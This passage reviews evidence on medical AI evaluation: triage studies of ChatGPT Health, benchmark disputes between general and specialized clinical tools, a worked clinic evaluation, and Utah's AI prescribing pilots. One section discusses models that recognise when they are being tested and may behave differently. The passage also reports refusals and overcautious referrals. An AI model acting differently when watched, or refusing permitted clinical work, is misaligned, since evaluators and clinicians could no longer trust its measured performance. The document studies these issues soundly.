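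One reviewer pointed out that changing details such as race barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses weren't 960 separate tests. The reviewer had also asked the team to let ChatGPT Health answer in its own words. The team kept the letter answers because they made scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that free conversation might produce more qualified advice. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, since real users give less complete information than a vignette does. That argument is less convincing because the test didn't let the system ask for missing information.

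ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a crisis message to people with suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had identified a method of suicide, it showed the message in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 runs with them. This failure is harder to attribute to the required answer format, which was the same in both versions.

### The same vignettes in other formats

According to Kucharski, a member of OpenAI's health team replied that the company had repeated the test and let the model respond naturally. In over 80% of the apparently worrying cases, the model asked for more context. This supports the complaint about the format, but asking a question doesn't show that the model would have sent the patient to hospital after getting the answer.

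Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney made the same complaint in a preprint. In their first experiment, five models scored 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages and free-text answers than with an exam-style prompt. When they had to pick a letter, three of the models chose the emergency department for a severe asthma attack in 0–24% of runs, but they always recommended it when they answered in their own words. But the team wrote its own scenarios, and the patient-style condition changed several things at once.

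In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then tested six leading models in four formats on the 60 vignettes that Mount Sinai had released. The models scored slightly lower when they answered patient-style messages freely than when they answered the original prompt, which reversed the team's earlier overall result. The title of an earlier version of the preprint attributed triage failure to format and "not model capability", but the researchers narrowed both the title and the conclusion.

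The table shows how often the systems chose the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. Two language models judged the free-form answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style message, free answer | Six models, patient-style message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
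| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | 81% (calculated) | 81.8% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

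In the fourth format, the researchers kept the original wording but removed the instructions to answer with a letter. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage of the emergencies rose to 35%.

The advice behind the 50% for free answers was often close to correct, even though the figure seems to replicate Mount Sinai's 52%. Every answer the judges scored below D got a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case that gave only symptoms, the models told the patient to test her glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The judges' instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

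Of the 720 free answers, 60% made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A real patient could have answered, but the test ended after one message.

In this comparison, the models produced a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring, becoming more urgent when they had to pick a letter. A member of the public would normally read the free-text answer. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but that is one doctor's judgment of a small sample.

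#### Who is right about the asthma case

The Macquarie team's doctor also disagreed with Mount Sinai's answer key on asthma. In the version with findings, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. His blood oxygen is slightly low, his carbon dioxide is slightly high, and he can breathe out at only about 60% of his best rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines in which this pattern is a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually chose C and noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

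ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall from 52% to 8% if C were accepted for both asthma vignettes, and to 28% if C were accepted only for the vignette without findings. The second change seems easier to defend, because all six models chose D when given the findings and the original prompt. Three doctors and published guidelines also supported Mount Sinai's answer key.

#### What the two studies establish together

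The 52% figure can't be used as a general estimate of how often AI systems miss emergencies, because it depends on two medical conditions, a disputed answer key and a format in which questions weren't allowed. The Macquarie results don't show that ChatGPT Health reliably recognizes emergencies either, because the team tested models through developer interfaces, not the product itself.

ChatGPT Health's answers on ketoacidosis with laboratory results remain a concern. It chose C in 5 of 16 runs, sometimes even though it had named the condition correctly. The six other models never made this mistake with the original prompt, so the prompt doesn't force it. But they were tested on only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health missed only the asthma case without findings, which the other models usually missed too. Testing the other models on all 16 variants would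 show whether ChatGPT Health is worse.

The later paper *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages meant to spare the chatbots from having to ask questions. Each message had to contain every fact needed to choose the right level of urgency. The chatbots still under-triaged 23 emergencies, and reported high confidence every time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so a clinic couldn't use reported confidence to find the mistakes.

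#### Urgency that the answer does not reflect

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tested three small models on the same 60 vignettes. Answering freely raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered another's by 10. The third model's accuracy fell by 7 points, which could have been chance.

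The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity as they processed each case. In both formats, the classifiers could almost perfectly separate cases that might need emergency care from the rest. This information was weaker at the point where the models picked an answer letter, which suggests that much of the format's effect arises when the models answer.

This is the gap between competence and performance that Firestone described, though the evidence is limited. A classifier may find information that the model can't use, and a skill doesn't help patients if no practical format can bring it out. In other work the researchers cite, four attempts to adjust another small model's internal activity failed to reliably close a similar gap.

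### The dispute over specialized clinical tools

The makers of specialized medical tools raised similar objections in June 2026. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from a medical reference service, with three general models, and the general models did better on all three tests. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on MedQA and HealthBench, and the published peer-review file gives the ratings for real queries.

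| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | 100 real queries (rated 1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, OpenEvidence scored three questions below Claude. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, but the reviewers objected strongly to that test. OpenAI created HealthBench, an OpenAI model had marked all the answers in the first version of the study, and another OpenAI model had scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single marker with a panel of three models, but these were the same three general models being tested. One reviewer replied that ratings by doctors should be the main evidence.

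The reviewers also said that the general models might have seen the public benchmarks in training. They objected that the team had typed questions into the specialized tools' websites but reached the general models through developer interfaces, where hidden instructions and length limits may differ. The team answered that the specialized tools had no developer interface.

Timing may also have lowered the specialized tools' scores. The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) used older general models, which the team replaced with newer ones in February 2026. The team lists access dates for the specialized tools in both autumn 2025 and February 2026, so some of those tools' answers were probably months older than the general models'.

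#### The test with real queries

The strongest evidence is a test the team added in response to the reviewers. It used 100 questions that clinicians had sent to a private GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, so the questions were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and all twelve ranked the general models above the specialized tools. Google's AI search summary, included for comparison, scored 3.27, about the same as the specialized tools.

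The raters often differed on individual answers, though usually by only one point. They found no significant difference in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, so the researchers suggested that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The questions may also have favored general models, because they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model.

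UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. If the raters gave every refusal a 1, UpToDate averaged about 3.7 on the questions it answered, which would put it level with the best general models. A doctor may still prefer a tool that refuses less often, but a clinic should know whether a low score came from poor answers or from refusals.

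#### The makers' reply

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence called for a retraction of the study and a public apology. OpenEvidence alleged serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product but were turned down. Eric Oermann, who led the research, said his team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected to the small sample, which others couldn't reproduce because the researchers had published only some of the real queries.

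OpenEvidence also attacked the benchmarks, saying in a critique quoted by Kucharski that other models had already seen common test questions and their answers. The company also gives an example in which HealthBench marked its tool down by 20% for not using a particular email header. If the example is accurate, that deduction has very little to do with medical skill.

But OpenEvidence had advertised its perfect score on a public sample of the exam that MedQA imitates. If public questions are poor evidence because models may have memorized them, that score is poor evidence too, unless the company can show that its system hadn't seen the questions. Kucharski quotes an investor making a similar point, that a company that relies on benchmarks to promote itself will also be judged by them.

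A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models. Spichak reports that the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers. That doesn't make the result wrong, but any concern about the NYU team's interests should extend to OpenEvidence's.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and a request to pick one of four letters is an obvious clue. It might take more care than it would with a patient, as a doctor may when an assessor is watching. Or it might treat the case as a puzzle and choose the answer that exam writers usually want.

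Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. The leading models in the study did better than chance at telling test material from real use. A clinic would need to know whether a medical model gives patients different advice when it recognizes a test, but the study didn't measure this.

The 2026 medical studies discussed here don't isolate this effect either. The Macquarie team's patient-style messages looked less like an exam, but the wording had changed too. Asadi and colleagues came closer when they found higher scores for prompts that named the benchmark, but the name may have helped the models recall the questions rather than recognize a test. To separate these two explanations, researchers could give a model new cases and change only one line, stating either that the case comes from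 a test or that a patient is waiting for the answer.

### The same doubts for a pass and a fail

A doubt about a test should apply whether a model fails or passes it. OpenAI complained that Mount Sinai's test allowed only one reply, but OpenAI's own HealthBench also allows only one, so a high score there is equally weak evidence that a model can ask the right questions. Likewise, a critic of AI who thinks a 95% exam score proves little about real patients shouldn't treat a 52% failure rate from four written vignettes as proof of danger.

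The doubt may not apply equally to passes and failures, because some flaws push scores in only one direction. Memorized questions raise a score, so they can make a pass misleading but can't excuse a low score. If OpenEvidence's system had also seen the MedQA questions, its errors would look worse. Banning models from asking questions usually makes a test harder. The six models that sent every ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results to hospital did so despite the ban, which makes their success on that case more convincing.

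Multiple-choice answers can raise or lower a model's score. They lowered the smallest model's triage accuracy in the study of internal activity, but the same paper cites an experiment in which models used superficial cues to beat doctors on questions about made-up medicine. An evaluator therefore has to find out which effect the format had on the system she is testing.

If a flaw in the test explains a failure, the evaluator should discard the result, not count it as a pass. A developer who shows that a triage test was unfair still has to show that its system can recognize an emergency.

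## How an evaluator in a clinic should judge

A clinic doesn't need to settle whether an AI system is good at medicine. It needs to know whether one product can do one job for its own patients, and an evaluator can find out in ten steps:

1. State the task, the patients and the setting.
2. State what would count as failure.
3. Ask which evidence supports each link from the developer's scores to the clinic's work.
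4. Test the system on local cases it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat the test with inputs removed or altered.
6. Check whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it declines when it should.
7. Compare it with the staff who do the task now.
8. Run it silently on live cases.
9. Test it with the people who would use it.
10. Monitor it after adoption, and retest it when the model changes.

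The cheaper steps mostly come first, so if a system fails one of them, the clinic doesn't have to pay for the rest. The system can't influence any patient's care until step 9.

In this invented example, a walk-in clinic sees 30 patients a day and is considering a triage assistant, a program that rates how urgently each patient needs care. Patients type their symptoms on a tablet when they arrive, and a nurse adds a short note with their pulse, temperature and oxygen level. The assistant reads both and rates the patient as an emergency, a same-day case or routine.

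### Before the first test

"Helping with triage" could mean many jobs, so the evaluator writes down a narrower one. The assistant will rate adults who walk in during opening hours, and the nurse will see the rating before she calls the patient. This description determines which cases belong in the test, so good results wouldn't justify using the assistant for children or phone calls.

Next she defines a miss as an emergency that the assistant rates as less urgent. The clinic wants good evidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, and it will accept false alarms for at most 15% of other patients. It needs the second limit because an assistant that rated every patient an emergency would never miss one. She sets both limits before she sees any results, because a 3% miss rate looks more acceptable after three months of work on the project.

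She also decides who will judge which patients were emergencies. Two doctors will read each patient's record, including entries from the week after the visit, without seeing the assistant's rating. The result can depend on the answer key, as it largely did in the asthma cases given to ChatGPT Health.

The developer offers an exam score of 96% and a study from a large hospital's emergency department. The evaluator asks what supports each link in Kane's chain from these results to her own patients. The exam score suggests that the assistant knows enough medicine. The hospital study is closer to the job, but nurses there typed every message, so it gives little evidence of how the assistant performs when patients describe their own symptoms. She also asks whether the developer tested the version now on sale. She can then concentrate her own tests on the links that lack support.

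### How much 300 visits can prove

The evaluator collects the records of 300 recent visits, which the developer has never had. Fifteen of the visits were emergencies, and the assistant catches all of them.

Fifteen is a small number. If the assistant's true miss rate is p, its chance of missing none of n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

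upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 emergencies, the limit is about 18%. A perfect result is therefore compatible with an assistant that misses nearly one emergency in five.

| Emergencies, none missed | Visits needed if 5% are emergencies | Days at 30 visits a day | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 10 | 18% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 40 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 3,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
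| 300 | 6,000 | 200 | 1.0% |

To bring the limit under 1%, the clinic needs about 300 emergencies, or 6,000 visits at the same rate. One miss raises that to about 473 emergencies, or nearly 9,500 visits.

Searching old records for emergencies alone could save the clinic time, but it would find mostly emergencies that somebody recognized. It might miss a patient whom the nurse sent home and who then went to a different hospital. The clinic would also need ordinary visits to count false alarms.

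In the 300 visits, the assistant rated 57 of the 285 patients who did not need emergency care (20%) as emergencies, which is over the clinic's limit. Only 15 of the 72 patients it flagged needed emergency care, and a nurse who learns that about four in five alarms are false will probably start to ignore them.

### Taking away the nurse's judgment

The evaluator reads the 15 emergency records and notices that many arrival notes contain a remark such as "looks unwell, taken straight through". She deletes these remarks and runs the cases again. The assistant now catches 9 of the 15.

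Some of the assistant's perfect score came from the nurse's remarks, much as the pneumonia networks got some of theirs by recognizing the hospital. In use, the assistant would be weakest when the nurse hadn't noticed anything wrong, which is when she would most need it. Deleting the remarks also removes real information, so the evaluator gives the same shortened notes to two nurses from another clinic. Each catches 13 of the emergencies, which suggests that the notes still contain enough information to recognize most of them.

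She then alters facts that should change the rating. In 50 routine cases, she lowers the patient's oxygen level from 98% to 88%, and the assistant should rate each case as more urgent. Spelling mistakes or a different surname should not change the rating. She runs each case several times.

### Confidence, and when to decline

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The triage assistant reports one of three confidence levels with each rating, and it rated 240 of the original 300 visits correctly.

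| Stated confidence | Visits | Correct ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| 80% | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

The assistant is overconfident at every level, by 8 percentage points on average, but its confidence is still useful for deciding which ratings to check. If the nurse herself rated the 100 visits where the assistant was less confident, it would be right on 88% of the other 200, though she would still be rating a third of the visits.

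Calibration alone isn't enough. An assistant that reported 80% confidence for every patient would be perfectly calibrated on these visits, but the nurse couldn't use its confidence to decide whom to check. The psychiatric triage chatbots nearly had this problem, since they reported high confidence in almost all their ratings.

The assistant should also decline to rate some patients and pass them to the nurse. To test this, the evaluator adds 20 cases that the assistant can't or shouldn't rate, such as a blank message, a message that breaks off halfway and a mother writing about her baby. The assistant declines only 8 of them. The evaluator also counts how often it declines ordinary cases, since an assistant that passed everyone to the nurse would be safe but useless.

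### Comparison with staff, and a silent trial

The clinic's nurses missed 2 of the 15 emergencies during the 300 visits, and the assistant missed none. This is very weak evidence that the assistant is better, because they disagreed on only two emergencies. If they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same side half the time. The comparison uses the decisions the nurses made with the patient in front of them, because that is the care the assistant would have to improve on.

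The developer now changes the assistant so it ignores the nurse's remarks and raises fewer alarms. The old results may not apply to the new version, so the clinic starts a silent trial, in which the assistant rates patients as they arrive but staff don't see the ratings. Over 200 days, the assistant rates 6,000 patients, 300 of whom are emergencies.

| Silent trial, 300 emergencies | Missed | Share |
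|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 24 | 8% |
| Assistant | 6 | 2% |
| Both | 2 | 0.7% |

The assistant's false alarms have fallen to 12% of patients without emergencies, which is within the clinic's limit. But it fails the 1% limit on missed emergencies, and its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. It still missed far fewer emergencies than the nurses did. The clinic shouldn't quietly relax its limit, but it can consider using the assistant only for a second opinion, with the nurse still rating every patient. If staff had acted on every alarm from either one, they would have missed 2 emergencies instead of 24.

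With more cases, an evaluator can also see where the assistant fails. It missed four of the 30 emergencies in which the patient typed in a language other than English (13%), and two of the other 270. The 300 visits could not have revealed this because they included too few emergencies to divide into groups.

A silent trial also reveals practical faults that do not appear in old records. In 8% of visits in this trial, the rating arrived after the nurse had called the patient, so it would have been too late to use.

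Hiding the ratings creates an ethical problem if the assistant flags an emergency that the nurse has missed, as the death after hidden alerts at Penda Health shows. A clinic should decide before the trial who will review the hidden alerts and how quickly. A doctor who checks them within the hour may save a patient, though the trial is then no longer completely silent.

### Real users, and the years after adoption

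The clinic next shows nurses the ratings on half of its days, chosen at random, because a silent trial can't show how they will respond to an alarm. Using the results of both trials, the clinic can compare AI alone, staff alone and staff with AI. After another 200 days, the nurses have missed 12 of 150 emergencies without the ratings and 7 of 150 with them.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The silent trial suggests that the nurses would have missed only about one of the 150 if they had acted on every alarm, so they probably overruled some correct alarms. The evaluator should read those cases before she blames the assistant or the nurses. A small clinic may never see enough emergencies to prove a benefit on its own, which is a good reason to pool results with other clinics.

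Once a clinic adopts the assistant, missed cases become harder to find. If a nurse and the assistant both rate a patient as routine and he goes home, the clinic may never hear that he had a heart attack that night. To find such cases, the clinic can phone a random sample of patients with routine ratings a week after their visits, as Penda phoned its patients.

Monitoring is also slow. Suppose an update raises the assistant's miss rate from 1% to 5%. The clinic sees 1.5 emergencies a day, so it would need about 40 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. It can find out much faster if it keeps the 300 emergencies from the silent trial and tests each new version on them before it goes live. At a 5% miss rate, the new version would miss about 15. The clinic should keep these cases from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them.

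### Trust for one task at a time

Teaching hospitals already grant trust this way, one task at a time. Medical educators divide a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities, such as admitting a patient with pneumonia, which supervisors can hand to trainees once they have shown they can do them. A common scale of trust has five levels: watching only, acting with a supervisor in the room, acting with one on call, acting alone, and supervising others. A trainee may be trusted to admit pneumonia patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room when she inserts a chest drain.

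The invented clinic could make the same kind of decision. It could use the assistant as a second opinion for adults who type in English, keep it silent for adults who type in other languages until the clinic has more evidence, and not use it for children. If the clinic instead declared the assistant "safe for triage", staff might reasonably use it for all three groups.

The comparison with trainees is imperfect because a supervisor also relies on what she knows of a trainee's honesty and willingness to ask for help, and she can expect the trainee to improve with practice. An evaluator instead has to test directly whether a system declines when it should. A new version of the model is more like a new trainee than the same trainee with more experience, so an evaluator shouldn't automatically trust it because she trusted the old one.

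Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, build on entrustable activities to describe exactly what a clinical AI system can do, using eight dimensions. Five describe the work by condition, phase of care, setting, professional role and task. The other three describe the system's authority, whom it deals with and where it enters a person's reasoning. The dimensions give billions of combinations, and the researchers argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another.

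This claim is probably too strong. In the cited analyses, fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance in outside tests, but the average loss on a standard measure of accuracy was 8%. Most of the performance carried over, at least to new images of the same kind. A clinic has to rely to some extent on evidence from elsewhere, because no one can test billions of combinations. The eight dimensions are more useful as a checklist for finding how the developer's test differs from the clinic's own work.

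AI agents are systems that carry out several steps of work by themselves. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues, 2026) calls for benchmarks that assess agents' clinical reasoning, the safety of their process and their use of resources as well as their final output. For example, two agents might both diagnose a blood clot, one after ordering a single scan and the other after ordering the same scan and six unnecessary blood tests. If the benchmark scored only the diagnosis, both would get the same score.

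The two papers agree that a score for final answers leaves out much of what matters in clinical work, but following their advice would take a hospital different amounts of work. Filling in eight dimensions takes an afternoon. Taking "minimal evidence" literally would be impractical, because a hospital with three sites and four uses for a system would need 12 separate tests, or 3,600 emergencies if each test used 300. Checking an agent's process takes clinicians' time on every case. If reading all its steps takes 15 minutes and checking its final answer takes two, 300 cases take 75 hours instead of 10. A hospital could save some of that time by having software count the tests and prescriptions an agent orders. These counts are also more reliable than an agent's written reasoning.

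### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. It had authorized about 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Most of the tools it has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks, as Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. Makers bring most new devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. This doesn't establish how well a device would work with a particular clinic's patients.

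Some software needs no FDA authorization. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that offer optional recommendations, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. A clinic therefore can't assume a product on sale has passed a federal test of its skill.

Utah has published much more about what it asked of one company, Doctronic, which sells an AI health assistant. In October 2025 Doctronic signed an agreement that lets its system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances, if a doctor has already prescribed the drug. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The FDA had said in January that the matter was outside its authority, according to Becker's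 Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

Doctronic's main evidence of its system's skill was a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone visits, which it cited in its proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%.

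Neither figure measures whether the system can renew prescriptions safely. An urgent-care patient has a new problem, whereas someone who renews a blood pressure drug may feel well while her kidneys are failing. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also identifies chronic disease as the area where a patient's past results matter most. Doctronic's system checks a record of dispensed drugs, which doesn't reliably include laboratory results or a recent diagnosis. The Office defended the pilot partly by arguing that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information. The comparison with current practice is fair, but the Office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and talks to her in person.

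Utah's main safeguard is supervision that decreases in stages. Doctors first approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review renewals afterwards, and finally check a sample. The state has used the same approach for Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026, as HealthDay reports in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

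| Stage | Doctronic, renewals (original agreement) | Nolla, acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctor checks a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| 95% upper limit on serious errors if the first stage finds none (calculated) | 1.2% | 3.0% |

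The last row uses the same formula as the triage example. Even after a perfect first stage, Doctronic could still make a serious error in about one of every 84 renewals. For acne creams, a limit of 3% may be acceptable because most side effects are mild. Utah later made the first stage stricter. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This is close to entrustment by task, since a good record with allergy tablets no longer helps to release blood thinners from review.

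The sampling in the final stage would detect problems slowly. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 2% were wrong, a 5% sample would contain no wrong renewals in about a third of months.

Utah also required Doctronic to report how often doctors agreed with its system, but the original agreement set no pass mark. The Office now says a tool must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

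Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend about six or seven renewals that a doctor wasn't ready to approve. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, those prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them. Not all of them would be dangerous, since a missing test result may turn out to be normal. But the doctors judged the renewals from information that the system had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a symptom, they could have wrongly agreed with it. An independent check would have another clinician interview some of the patients without seeing the system's recommendation.

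About three months into the pilot, the Office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it knew of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. In May it wrote that the safety of AI renewals in real use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". It proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list, and the drug has since been removed. It also asked for current laboratory results before renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots.

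In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that renewals require clinical judgment, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. That is a reasonable defence of the service as it then was, but it isn't evidence that the system could do the job with less review.

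The process has since become stricter. A working group from the board now comments on proposals, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

### Licensing AI systems like practitioners

Bressman and colleagues propose going further and licensing AI systems much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They argue that the FDA's process suits single-purpose tools but not language models, which have many uses and may combine the work of several companies. Under the plan described in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a system would first pass tests of defined competencies, then complete a supervised pilot, a kind of residency,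 at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Hospitals could narrow that list, the developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could suspend the licence.

According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the idea, especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision. Congress has considered a bill that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval, so the question of who should authorize them is timely.

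Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". In the editorial's summary, they identify two difficulties: deciding who is responsible for a system and finding regulators with enough expertise. A board knows whom to discipline when a doctor makes a mistake, but if a hospital adjusts one company's model and connects it to another company's software, each can blame the others. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for higher-risk functions, and shift liability to the developer as the system becomes more independent. This answers part of the objection but doesn't settle how several developers should divide the blame.

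A national exam for AI systems could also repeat the mistake of treating exam scores as evidence of clinical skill. The residency is a better safeguard because it tests the system at work. Yearly retests may be too infrequent for a model that changes every few months. Discussing the Utah pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that a developer may be able to change a system significantly once it is in use, with less scrutiny than the system first received. A change to the model would need to end the licence, or at least trigger a retest.

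A fault in a licensed model could also affect every clinic that uses it on the same day, whereas a doctor with a dangerous habit harms her own patients. Models should therefore be tested more strictly than doctors, and a shared licence would make that practical. An accredited centre could collect the 300 emergencies once for every clinic that wanted the assistant, and each clinic would then only need to test how the assistant works with its own patients and nurses.
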